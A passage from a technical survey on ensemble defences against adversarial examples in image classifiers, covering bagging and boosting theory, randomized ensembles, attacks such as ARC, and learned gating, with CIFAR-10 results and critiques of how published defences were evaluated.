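Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed this exponential cost in data and replaced boosting with a simpler method. Bagging draws many random samples from the training pictures, with repetition, trains one classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class has no robust errors, the robust error of the vote is at most a constant times

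(d + log(1/δ)) / n

where n is the number of training pictures and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

A single classifier trained with RERM may have an adversarial example for a large share of new pictures, however much data it has seen. But classifiers trained on different samples have different adversarial examples, and the attacker has to send the same altered picture to all of them. Montasser shows that, for an average picture, even the worst altered version fools only a small share of the classifiers, roughly d/n.

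Bagging needs a number of classifiers proportional to d*, and Montasser proves that some classes require this many. For these classes, a learner that runs RERM fewer than d* times can fail however much data it has. In ordinary learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough to use the data optimally. In the worst case d* is exponential in d, but for many natural classes the two are close.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently reached the same rate, slightly later, and extended it to the case where no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. To come within ε of the best robust error in the class, the number of pictures needed is proportional to

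- (d + log(1/δ)) / ε, if the best robust error is zero
- (d + log(1/δ)) / ε², otherwise

Both match the lower limits for ordinary learning, so in the worst case robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data. The method, binomial bagging, keeps each training picture with probability ½ and averages the classifiers trained on all possible subsets. The main step of the proof is that, when a perfectly robust classifier exists, a classifier can err on an altered training picture only if its subset left that picture out. If the vote failed on many left-out pictures, a large share of the subsets would have to leave out many of the same pictures, but too few subsets do.

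Both papers assume two classes, a known perturbation set, and training pictures drawn independently from the same source as later ones. They also assume that RERM runs exactly, whereas adversarial training only approximates it. Averaging over all subsets is infeasible, since 50,000 training pictures have 2^50,000 subsets. The guarantees are also informative only if the number of pictures is much larger than d. A ResNet-18, a common medium-sized network, has about 11 million weights, and a network's VC dimension usually grows with the number of weights. So the theorems show that a vote can overcome a real limit on single classifiers, but they do not predict the accuracy of a vote over CIFAR-10 networks.

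### Margin boosting

Boosting can also guide the training of real networks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, define the margin of a vote at an altered picture as the share of votes for the correct class minus the largest share for any wrong class. They look for the vote whose smallest margin, over all the training pictures and all their altered versions, is as large as possible:

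max over votes Q of [ min over (x, y) and z in P(x) of margin(Q, z, y) ]

They prove that this produces a vote with no robust errors on the training set if, for any weighting of the altered pictures, each paired with one wrong label, some classifier chooses the correct label more often than the paired wrong one by at least a fixed amount. No boosting method can guarantee the same result under a weaker condition. An earlier method by Abernethy and colleagues requires classifiers that are often right on whole perturbation sets, a harder condition to meet.

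The practical version trains networks one after another. Each new network starts from the previous one's weights and is trained to correctly classify altered pictures that fool it and the earlier networks together. Its loss raises the logit of the correct class and lowers those of the wrong classes. The results below are for CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
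|---|---|---|
| First network | 81.34% | 51.92% |
| Five networks trained as one large model | 82.61% | 51.73% |
| One deeper network of similar total size | 82.67% | 52.32% |
| Five networks with Abernethy and colleagues' boosting | 82.78% | 53.28% |
| Five networks with margin boosting | 86.16% | 54.42% |

Size alone does not explain the gain, since the deeper network was barely more robust than the first network and the five networks trained as one model were slightly less robust. But the theory is about voting, while the experiment averaged logits. The attack was also weak. When Zhang and colleagues tested single networks, one trained with a method called GAIR scored 58.99% under twenty-step PGD and 44.04% under AutoAttack. They did not report AutoAttack results for the boosted ensembles, so the 2.1-point advantage over the deeper network is uncertain.

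### Interactive global adversarial training

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, proved a result for two networks combined by averaging their probabilities or by taking the higher of the two probabilities for each class. It concerns ambiguous pairs, which are two examples from different classes that lie very close together. Formally, their ℓ₂ distance is at most

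1 / (J · B · √(C(λ² − ξ)))

where C is the number of classes, λ limits how sharply the gradient of the loss changes, B limits a quantity computed from the network's weights and activations, ξ is a constant no larger than λ², and J is an adjustable number above 2. On such pairs, the theorem gives the two-network combination a lower expected error than a single network.

The theorem covers only multilayer perceptrons (a simple kind of network) with a smooth loss. It also assumes that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one example of a pair correctly with a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J and wrongly gives the other the same label with a lower score. When a network is wrong, it must assign little probability to the remaining classes.

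In effect, right answers have to be more confident than wrong ones. Suppose one network gives cat 0.7 and dog 0.3 on a cat photograph, and the other gives cat 0.4 and dog 0.6. Averaging gives cat 0.55, and taking the higher score gives cat 0.7 against 0.6 for dog, so both rules correctly choose cat. If an attacker raises the second network's dog score to 0.8, both rules choose dog. The theorem compares errors on fixed examples without searching over a perturbation set, so it does not show that the combination resists an attacker. It also compares the pair with an average single network, not with the better of the two.

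Deng and Mu used the theorem to motivate a training method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT). It makes adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and trains a single member on each one. The member is chosen at random, with a preference for those that already give the correct class a high probability. With eight members, the highest-ranked one receives the example about half the time. When the ensemble is wrong, a further penalty reduces the highest probability that any member gives to any class.

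They applied iGAT to existing ensembles of eight small networks and tested them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack before and after iGAT.

| Original training | Averaging | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.53 → 40.36 | 27.72 → 29.83 |
| DVERGE | 39.20 → 39.48 | 35.15 → 35.71 |
| Synergy-of-Experts | 32.68 → 34.50 | 18.37 → 19.65 |
| CLDL | 37.04 → 37.14 | 15.30 → 17.03 |

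CLDL trains for diversity in both predictions and gradients. Only ADP improved substantially. With CLDL on CIFAR-100, the averaged accuracy fell from 15.52% to 14.36%. The paper's headline gain of up to 17% is ADP's relative increase under PGD, from 39.63% to 46.27%. Taking the highest score was worse than averaging in every case, probably because one confidently wrong member can decide the answer. The best result, 40.36%, is below the 46.94% that the single network with ordinary adversarial training achieved in the voting study, although this comparison ignores differences in network design.

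### Collaborative ensemble adversarial training

Collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT) deals more directly with the joint decision. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) motivates it with an ensemble of three models, A, B and C. If B and C disagree about a picture, A has the casting vote, so A's training should concentrate on that picture.

All the members train on adversarial examples made against their averaged probabilities, and each has its own loss. While A trains, an added penalty discourages it from changing its output between the clean picture and the attacked one. CEAT multiplies this penalty by

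exp(μ · |p_B − p_C|)

where p_B and p_C are the probabilities that B and C give to the correct class on the attacked picture. The factor is 1 if they agree. With μ = 5 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 20. A similar term with its own setting, λ, protects accuracy on clean pictures.

CEAT averaged the probabilities of three small networks and reached 85.74% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51.75% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The best competing ensemble method reached 81.21% and 47.71%. On CIFAR-100, CEAT scored 27.72% under AutoAttack and the same competitor scored 22.32%. Adding a fourth network, or using three networks of different depths, raised CEAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 53%. Other settings of λ and μ raised clean accuracy to 89.14% but lowered robust accuracy to 46.74%, below the competitor's.

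Most of CEAT's advantage seems to come from its basic training scheme, in which every member learns from the pictures that fool the whole ensemble. Without any of the added terms, the same networks scored 56.36% under twenty-step PGD, compared with 51.44% for the best competitor. The full method scored 59.25%, and removing only the weighting of pictures by disagreement reduced that to 58.43%, so the weighting explains little of the advantage. Li and colleagues ran this breakdown only with PGD and a similar attack. AutoAttack may also overestimate the robustness of averaged probabilities, as it did for GAL ensembles.

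### Being right at the same altered picture

The more successful methods all select or train members so that most of them are correct on the same altered picture. The selection procedure for votes counts the pictures that two of three members get right. Boosting gives more weight to altered pictures that the current vote handles badly, and the basic scheme behind CEAT trains every member on the picture that fools the group.

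Training the combined output directly does not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks as one large model, and the result was no more robust than the first boosted network. The five networks shared a single loss, which can be low even if some members are wrong, as long as the others compensate. In margin boosting and CEAT, each member has to classify the jointly attacked picture correctly itself. This may explain the difference, but the two experiments differ in other ways too, so the explanation needs a direct test.

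iGAT fits the pattern least well, because it gives each attacked picture to only one member. That can help an average if the chosen member becomes confident enough, but it does not build a majority, and iGAT's gains under AutoAttack were mostly small.

Requiring most members to be right also limits what a vote can gain, as expected from Cui and colleagues' capacity argument. The best vote from the pool of seven defences gained 2.2 points over the strongest network in the pool, and the best vote without TRADES-AWP gained 4.3 points, using about three times the computation of a single network.

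## Does choosing a defence at random do better?

A system can pick one member at random for each picture and return its answer instead of taking a vote. Only that member has to be right, and the system runs only one network per picture. In the earlier example where each of three defences stopped one attack, the vote was always wrong, but picking a defence with equal probability is right a third of the time, whichever attack is used. When each defence stopped two attacks, the vote was right against all three, and a random pick would be right only two thirds of the time. The joint attack then beat the vote every time, while a random pick still has a one in three chance of choosing the defence that withstands it.

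The attacker may know the members and their probabilities, but not which member the system will draw for each new picture. This secrecy gives little protection by itself. One early defence resized and padded each picture at random, and its designers considered it computationally impossible to attack many of these random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and bypassed the defence. When the system draws from only a few members, the attacker can compute the average effect of the draw exactly. A random draw therefore helps only if the members fail on different altered pictures.

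### A game between attacker and defender

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. In the adversarial-examples game, the defender picks a defence, the attacker picks an attack, and the defender's payoff is the resulting robust accuracy. A player with a pure strategy always makes the same choice, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

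Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured these payoffs for several published defences. Two used friendly adversarial training, which stops altering a training picture once the network misclassifies it. One was a ResNet, a convolutional network, and the other was a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The table gives their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

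| | ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the ResNet | 45% | 84% |
| Attack on the transformer | 76% | 28.5% |

A defender who always uses the ResNet can count on 45%, and one who always uses the transformer on 28.5%. If the defender uses the ResNet with probability q, the expected accuracy is

- 45q + 84(1 − q) = 84 − 39q against the attack on the ResNet
- 76q + 28.5(1 − q) = 28.5 + 47.5q against the attack on the transformer

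The attacker will choose whichever is lower. Raising q lowers the first line and raises the second, so the defender does best where they are equal, at q = 55.5/86.5 ≈ 0.64. Both lines then give 59.0%, 14 percentage points more than the ResNet alone.

The attacker can do the same calculation. Attacking the ResNet with probability 0.55 and the transformer otherwise holds both defences to 59.0%. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

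The equilibrium depends on which attacks are in the table. Rathbun and colleagues also attacked the two defences together, which left the ResNet with 52% accuracy and the transformer with 40.5%. Both figures are higher than under the attacks on single defences, but the same altered picture can now fool both. Against this joint attack, the 64:36 mixture gets 47.9%. If the defender solves the game again with all three attacks, the best choice is to use the ResNet 86% of the time, which gives 50.4%. Adding one attack cuts the gain from 14 points to about five.

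### Game Theoretic Mixed Experts

With more defences and attacks, a linear program does the same job. Let R(d, a) be the robust accuracy of defence d under attack a, and λ(d) the probability of using d. The program is

maximise r, subject to

- Σ λ(d) · R(d, a) ≥ r for every attack a, summed over the defences
- Σ λ(d) = 1, with every λ(d) ≥ 0

The solution gives the highest accuracy r that the defender can guarantee against every attack in the table. A matching program gives the attacker's best mixture of attacks.

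Rathbun and colleagues first checked whether their defences were complementary by attacking each one separately. The attacks, made from pictures that all the defences classified correctly when unaltered, fooled the other defences 21.62% of the time on average. The rate varied widely between pairs of defences. Only 0.8% of the pictures made against a defence that applies one random transformation fooled the adversarially trained transformer, but 95.7% of those made against a version that applies five fooled the version that applies one.

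For the CIFAR-10 game, they used seven defences: the ResNet, the transformer, the two random-transformation defences, two spiking neural networks (whose units exchange discrete pulses), and Trash is Treasure, which alters each picture with an attack on one network, then passes it to another. They attacked every defence alone and every pair together. They altered 1,000 pictures with each attack, using 800 to calculate the payoffs and 200 to test the result.

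They also let the defender draw a small committee of defences instead of a single one. They combined the committee's outputs by averaging probabilities, which they call soft voting, or by plurality vote. The table below compares drawing with the computed probabilities and drawing with equal ones, using soft voting for the committees. Each cell gives robust accuracy, then clean accuracy. The game for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had four defences.

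| What the system draws | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One defence, equal probabilities | 51.64%, 89.00% | 18.25%, 56.50% |
| One defence, computed probabilities | 56.37%, 85.96% | 22.36%, 72.00% |
| A committee of up to four, equal probabilities | 54.31%, 95.00% | 12.93%, 70.40% |
| A committee of up to four, computed probabilities | 62.94%, 93.70% | 23.72%, 75.80% |

Choosing among the defences with equal probability beat the best single defence, which scored 45% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Tiny ImageNet. Computing the probabilities instead added about four to five points when the system drew one defence, and more when it drew committees.

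On Tiny ImageNet, the evenly drawn system's robust accuracy fell from 18.25% with single defences to 14.2%, 13.21% and 12.93% as the maximum committee size rose to two, three and four. Three of the four defences fell to 2% or less under their worst attack, so an average often included members that the attacker had made confidently wrong. The program could give such committees little or no weight, and its robust accuracy stayed between 22% and 24%.

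The probabilities it chose depended on more than each defence's own strength. For single defences on CIFAR-10, it gave the ResNet a probability of 0.365 and one of the spiking networks 0.270, although an attack on that spiking network reduced its accuracy to 0%. That attack had little effect on the other defences, and attacks on the others usually left the spiking network right on more than half of the pictures. The random-transformation defence with the highest clean accuracy, 98.4%, got a probability of zero.

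The paper's summary pairs accuracy figures from different systems. For CIFAR-10, it reports 63% robust and 96.2% clean accuracy, but the system with 62.94% robust accuracy had 93.70% clean accuracy, and the one with 96.20% clean accuracy had 61.24% robust accuracy. For Tiny ImageNet, it reports 24.5% robust and 72.6% clean accuracy, but the system with 24.51% robust accuracy, a plurality vote of up to three defences, had only 63.50% clean accuracy.

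### Counting abstentions as successes

The study's best-known result is a robust accuracy of 82.31% on CIFAR-10, 37.3 points higher than the best single defence. The system that achieved it abstains when the vote is tied, and an attack counts as successful only if the system returns a wrong label. The single defence had to label every picture, so part of the gain comes from abstaining rather than from combining defences. Without abstention, the gain is 17.9 points.

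In a committee of two, any disagreement is a tie. An attacker who fools only one member therefore counts as having failed, even though the system no longer labels the picture. To keep the program from producing a system that abstains on everything, Rathbun and colleagues added the unaltered pictures to the list of attacks. The resulting systems had a clean accuracy of 82.6% to 83.0%, almost the same as their robust accuracy, and neither figure changed much with committee size. Errors and abstentions on unaltered pictures therefore probably limit robust accuracy. The results don't show how many attacked pictures received a correct label.

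Measured robustness also depends heavily on the attack. Rathbun and colleagues built a detector from two undefended networks, and it kept 60.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their ordinary joint attack. Their improved version takes a wrong label that one of the networks already gives and pushes both networks towards it. This reduced robust accuracy to 10.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 85.3% to 0% on Tiny ImageNet.

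### Attacks missing from the table

The program guarantees an accuracy only against the attacks in its table. On the 200 test pictures, the measured accuracy differed from the program's prediction by only 1.73 points on average, which shows that the probabilities suit new pictures. The test doesn't show whether they suit new attacks, because those pictures were made with the same attacks as the other 800.

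The most obvious gap is that no attack targeted more than two defences at once, although the single-defence mixture for CIFAR-10 draws from five. Rathbun and colleagues give the computation required as one reason and acknowledge that their joint attack does not scale well beyond two. When they used it on three undefended networks, the networks still classified 63.3%, 31.6% and 45.5% of the pictures correctly, and averaging their probabilities gave 54.6%. Undefended networks normally have almost no robust accuracy at this budget, so the attack must have been weak.

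The single-defence mixture scored 56.37%. By a rough calculation, it would score about 21.5% if one altered picture could do to every member what the worst attack in the table does to that member alone. A real joint attack would probably do less damage, since the changes that fool different members may conflict, but the study's results don't show how much less.

The game also averages its payoffs over all the pictures, as if the attacker had to choose an attack, or a random mixture of attacks, before seeing the picture. A real attacker can try every attack on a picture and submit the version that fools the members with the highest combined probability of being chosen. In the game between the ResNet and the transformer, this would reduce the 59.0% to at most 53% if the two attacks succeeded independently, even without the joint attack.

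The attacks on the randomised defences also ran for only ten steps, the number that made ADP look robust in its first tests. A stricter test would search for new attacks against the computed mixture. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, used this idea to find optimal attacks on a set of classifiers, repeatedly computing a best response to the current weights and then updating those weights.

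### The theoretical case for randomising

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a version of the game with no fixed list in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. The defender may use any continuous two-class classifier, and the attacker may make any change within the budget. The attacker also receives a small penalty, either for each picture altered or for the distance moved. Without a penalty, the attacker would lose nothing by altering pictures that are already misclassified or whose classification can't be flipped.

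They proved that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The best attack on a classifier moves only the pictures near its decision boundary. The defender's best response is to relabel the region those pictures moved into, and a different attack then becomes best. They also proved that any fixed classifier does worse, by the game's penalised score, than a random mixture of that classifier and the best response to its optimal attack. Attacks on one of the two tend to fail on the other, so each attack succeeds only part of the time.

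Pinot and colleagues could not prove that the game has an equilibrium when both players randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues later showed in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) that approximate equilibria always exist in their version of the game.

To test the idea, Pinot and colleagues trained one network by adversarial training and a second on the adversarial examples that fool the first. The system chose between them at random, using the first 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, while clean accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. The adaptive attack ran PGD for 100 steps on the mixture's expected loss, which the attackers could compute exactly from the two probabilities.

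### Why the standard attack overrated random draws

The gain disappeared two years later, when Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that PGD on the expected loss can miss adversarial examples even when the members are linear classifiers. The gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so the attack in effect targets an intermediate classifier that is not in the ensemble.

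Pair 1 from the earlier two-feature example shows how this goes wrong. One member fails if s is above 0.8 and the other if t is above 0.8. An attacker with an ℓ₂ budget of 1 can fool the first member by moving s to 1, so a fair random choice between the two members is wrong half the time. But an attack that follows the summed gradient raises s and t equally and ends at s = t = 0.71, where neither member fails, so the test records the picture as fully robust.

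Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, works through the members in order of probability, starting with the most likely:

1. Treat the member as linear near the current picture, and find the direction to its nearest decision boundary.
2. Add enough of that direction to the perturbation to fool the member, if it is within reach, and rescale the total to the allowed size.
3. Keep the new perturbation only if the expected accuracy of the ensemble does not rise.

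The attack then repeats the whole pass. If the members are all linear and all classify the original picture correctly, it finds a perturbation that lowers the expected accuracy whenever one exists.

They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence with five kinds of network and attacked it in both ways. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Adversarial training alone | Random draw, PGD on expected loss | Random draw, ARC |
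|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Under the ARC attack, the random draw was less robust than its first member alone for every network tested, and on three other datasets, including ImageNet. The best policy was never to use the second member. Restarting the PGD attack ten times should have lowered the measured accuracy, but for ResNet-20 it rose from 61.10% to 62.95%. This suggests that the loss was a poor guide to errors.

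Simple arithmetic could have shown that the apparent accuracy of 61.10% was impossible. The second network was not robust, since it trained only on pictures made to fool the first. In the rebuilt ResNet-20 system, the first network was chosen about 90% of the time and was robust on at most 45.66% of the pictures. An attacker can fool the second network on those pictures and the first network on the rest, which leaves an accuracy of at most 0.4566 × 0.9 + 0.5434 × 0.1, or 46.5%.

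The same thing happened with a random choice among three DVERGE networks. Its accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was 43.36% under PGD and 14.88% under ARC, although each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial images made against the others.

### How much a random draw can gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out when a random draw does help. Their attacker knows the probabilities and picks the worst perturbation for each picture, which is stricter than the game that Rathbun and colleagues solved. For two members, let α be the probability of drawing the first. The error rate under attack is

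p(either) · max(α, 1 − α) + p(both) + p(first) · α + p(second) · (1 − α)

Here p(both) is the share of pictures on which a single change fools both members, and p(either) is the share on which the attacker can fool either member but needs a different change for each. p(first) is the share on which the attacker can fool only the first member, and p(second) is the share on which the attacker can fool only the second.

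If the members' own error rates under attack are η₁ and η₂, it follows that a random draw beats the better member only if p(either) is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best draw is then a fair coin toss, with an error rate of

½ (η₁ + η₂ − p(either))

Suppose both members fail on 45% of pictures, and p(either) is 20%. A coin toss between them then fails on 35%, so robust accuracy rises from 55% to 65%. If the second member fails on 70% instead, the gap between the two failure rates is 25 points, which is more than p(either), and choosing at random doesn't help. With two members, no probabilities other than an even split or always using the same member are ever uniquely best. The 64:36 mixture in the earlier game was therefore best only because the attacker could not choose a different attack for each picture.

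For a larger ensemble, with members numbered from the most to the least robust, the error rate is at least the smallest value of ηₖ/k, where ηₖ is the error rate of member k alone. Four members that each fail on half of the pictures could in principle reduce the ensemble's error rate to 12.5%. Choosing a member at random is also guaranteed to do no worse than using the least robust member alone, while averaging logits has no such guarantee.

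Gains in practice have been much smaller. Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, starts with an adversarially trained network. Each new network starts from the previous one's weights and trains on images made to fool the whole random ensemble, including the new network. During this training, BARRE also recomputes the probability of choosing each network. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 under an improved version of the ARC attack. The ResNet-18 ensemble has four networks, and the others have five.

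| Network | One network | Draw among separately trained networks | Draw among BARRE networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Most of the gain came from choosing at random among ordinary adversarially trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. BARRE added between 0.3 and 1.6 points. Its advantage over deterministic combinations is that it needs less computation. Four ResNet-18 networks trained by margin boosting and combined by adding their outputs reached 52.15%, almost the same as BARRE, but needed four times the computation for each picture. Both systems have to store all four networks.

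These figures may still be too high. ARC's guarantee covers only linear members, and even for those ARC is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) argues that an attack on a mixture should be both effective and maximal, as the paper defines those terms, and shows that existing attacks do not have both properties.

### When a fixed rule does as well

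With a random draw, an attacker may be able to succeed by submitting the same picture again, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. If an altered picture fools only one member, and that member is drawn with a probability of 0.64, submitting the picture three times produces at least one error with a probability of 95%.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes the randomness by making the draws in advance and taking a majority vote over them for every picture. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has, and the error under attack then stays closely related to that of the random system. When the draw is among only a few members, however, many advance draws amount to a weighted vote, which is always wrong if the attacker can fool members holding more than half the weight.

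*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that with two classes, some fixed rule always does at least as well as a random draw. For a random ensemble, the rule can be a weighted vote whose threshold need not be one half. Let w be the total draw probability of the members that label an altered picture "cat". The fixed rule answers "cat" if w is above a threshold T, and "dog" otherwise. If the attacker can push w down to 0.3 on a cat photograph, the random draw is right 30% of the time, and the fixed rule is right for every T below 0.3, which is 30% of the possible thresholds. The same holds for dogs. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed rules are therefore exactly as accurate as the draw, so at least one of them does as well or better.

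This does not contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, because their attacker is penalised for altering pictures, and randomising can reduce the attacker's gain without reducing the number of errors. Suppose every attack succeeds half of the time against a random draw, while against a fixed rule half of the attacks always succeed and the rest always fail. Both defences are then wrong on half of the pictures on average. If a success is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.1 per altered picture, the attacker gains an average of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per picture against the draw. Against the fixed rule, the attacker can alter only the pictures on which the attack will succeed, and gains an average of 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45.

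Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, note that most of this theory covers only two classes, and use graph theory to study the general case. With three classes, a random draw can beat every fixed rule. Suppose photographs of a cat, a dog and a frog are so similar that each pair shares one altered version. A fixed rule that is robust on the cat must label both of the cat's shared versions "cat", so it fails on the dog and the frog. The same argument applies to the other two animals, so a fixed rule can be robust on at most one of the three photographs. A system that tosses a coin between the two possible labels of each shared version is right half the time on all three. Choosing at random between just two members can produce this coin toss, even though neither member is robust on any of the photographs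 by itself.

The example works only if photographs of different classes can be altered into the same picture, which is probably rare for clear photographs at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Without such overlap, some fixed rule classifies every altered picture correctly, but it is difficult to find by training.

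## Can a learned gate send each input to the right defence?

A random draw uses the same probabilities for every picture. A gate instead reads the picture and decides which member to use, or how much weight each member gets. If member i outputs fᵢ(x), which may be probabilities or logits, and the gate gives it the weight aᵢ(x), the combined output is

F(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x), where every aᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and Σ aᵢ(x) = 1

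A hard gate gives one member all the weight, and a soft gate spreads the weight over several members. Averaging n members is the special case in which every weight is 1/n for every picture. The gate is usually a small neural network that learns from training pictures how to weight the members. Researchers call such a system a mixture of experts, in which the members are the experts and the gate is the router.

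A perfect hard gate picks a correct member for every altered picture that at least one member classifies correctly, so its robust accuracy equals the selection ceiling. A soft gate can occasionally do better. If the first of three classes is correct and two members give the classes probabilities of (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6), both members are wrong, but their average, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), is right.

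Choosing perfectly is hard, however. If two members disagree about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and one of them is right, picking the correct member is equivalent to classifying the picture, so the gate must itself be a robust classifier on such pictures. Its task is easier than classification only if something simpler than the class, such as the kind of scene or perturbation, predicts which member is right.

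### Why fixed weights can be worse

In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that weights that depend on the input can beat any fixed weights. They combine generative models, each trained on one source, such as an encyclopedia or computer code. The goal is to perform well on any mixture of these sources. The theory covers shifts in that mixture, not adversarial examples.

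Let rₖ be the error of expert k on its own source, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and suppose that no item belongs to two sources. With a fixed weight wₖ, the combination gives the items of source k only wₖ times the probability that expert k gives them, which raises the error there to rₖ − ln wₖ. Since the weights sum to 1, they cannot all be large, and the error on the worst source is at least

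ln(exp(r₁) + … + exp(rₚ))

For p perfect experts, this is ln p, or 0.69 for two and 1.39 for four. A gate that identifies the source can give the right expert nearly all the weight, and in the balanced case the guaranteed error falls to that of the worst expert. The gate brings no improvement if the experts are identical.

The adversary in this theory chooses the mixture of sources but cannot make an item from one source look like it came from another, which an attacker who alters pictures can do.

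*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) proves, for a regression problem, that experts trained on sufficiently different sub-problems have smaller Lipschitz constants than one model trained on everything. Their outputs therefore change more slowly as the input changes, which is a reason to expect some robustness to altered inputs. But the proof takes the division into sub-problems as given, and an attacker may be able to push an input from one expert to another.

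### Fooling the member or changing the choice

An attacker defeats a hard gate g by finding an altered picture z that the chosen member misclassifies, so that f_g(z)(z) ≠ y. The attacker can either fool the member the gate already chooses or make the gate choose a member that misclassifies the picture.

Suppose two members classify photographs as cat or dog. On a photograph of a cat, member A gives cat a probability of 0.8 and member B gives it 0.3. The gate gives A a weight of 0.9. In the table below, B's probability stays at 0.3.

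| Change to the picture | Weight on A | A's probability for cat | Soft gate | Hard gate | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | cat, 0.75 | cat | cat, 0.55 |
| Fools A | 0.9 | 0.4 | dog, 0.39 for cat | dog | dog, 0.35 for cat |
| Changes the weights | 0.3 | 0.8 | dog, 0.45 for cat | dog | cat, 0.55 |
| Half of each change | 0.6 | 0.6 | dog, 0.48 for cat | cat | dog, 0.45 for cat |

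Changing the weights defeats both gates but not plain averaging, and it leaves both members unaffected. The last row shows a danger for soft gates in particular. The combined answer is wrong even though member A is still right and still has the larger weight. Either half of the change alone would have left cat ahead, with 0.57 or 0.60.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, split the change in the combined output in the same way:

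Σ (aᵢ(x + δ) − aᵢ(x)) · fᵢ(x + δ) + Σ aᵢ(x) · (fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x))

The first sum comes from the gate and the second from the members. In the last row of the table, the sums are −0.09 and −0.18, which together lower the probability for cat from 0.75 to 0.48.

In an early design, Abbasi and colleagues decided against letting the generalist network choose among the specialists, because an attacker could fool it into activating the wrong ones.

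An ordinary gate can also miss the robust members when the attack doesn't target the gate. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation*, trained 48 experts to label the nodes of a graph, a set of items joined by links. Under a backdoor attack, which plants a trigger pattern in the training data, about a fifth of the experts were robust, meaning the attack succeeded against them less than 20% of the time. The gate sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to robust experts, so picking an expert at random would have done about as well. Backdoor attacks on graphs differ from small changes to a picture, but this result shows how far a learned gate can fall short of the selection ceiling.

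### Choosing a specialist by the type of perturbation

Maini and colleagues proposed a gate that sorts pictures by the type of perturbation, such as ℓ∞ or ℓ₂, and passes each one to a specialist trained against that type. This is attractive because a single network often defends poorly against several types at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a simple two-class task in which the attacker can either add small ℓ∞ noise or rotate and shift the input.

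One feature in this task predicts the label well, but a spatial change can hide it among N positions. The other features are weak, and ℓ∞ noise can overwhelm them. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands the noise but is vulnerable to the spatial change, while one that ignores the strong feature withstands the spatial change but is vulnerable to the noise. A classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least ½ − O(1/√N), which is close to that of random guessing when N is large.

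The theorem appears to favour specialists, but it also limits what a gate can do with them. The trade-off is inherent in the task, so it also applies to a gate with two specialists, which an attacker can treat as a single classifier. A gate that reliably picked the right specialist for altered inputs would let the system beat the limit, so no gate can do this in the theorem's task. Real pictures may be easier to sort than the inputs in this task.

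The argument for Maini and colleagues' design is that fooling the type classifier and a specialist together is harder than fooling either alone. Disguising an ℓ∞ perturbation as an ℓ₂ one restricts how the attacker can change the picture, so the ℓ₂ specialist may still give the right answer. The gate's mistakes are also less serious on perturbations that fall within both budgets, because both specialists trained against them. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, an ℓ∞ perturbation outside the ℓ₂ budget must alter at least 255 of the 3,072 pixel values, which may leave a pattern that a classifier can recognise.

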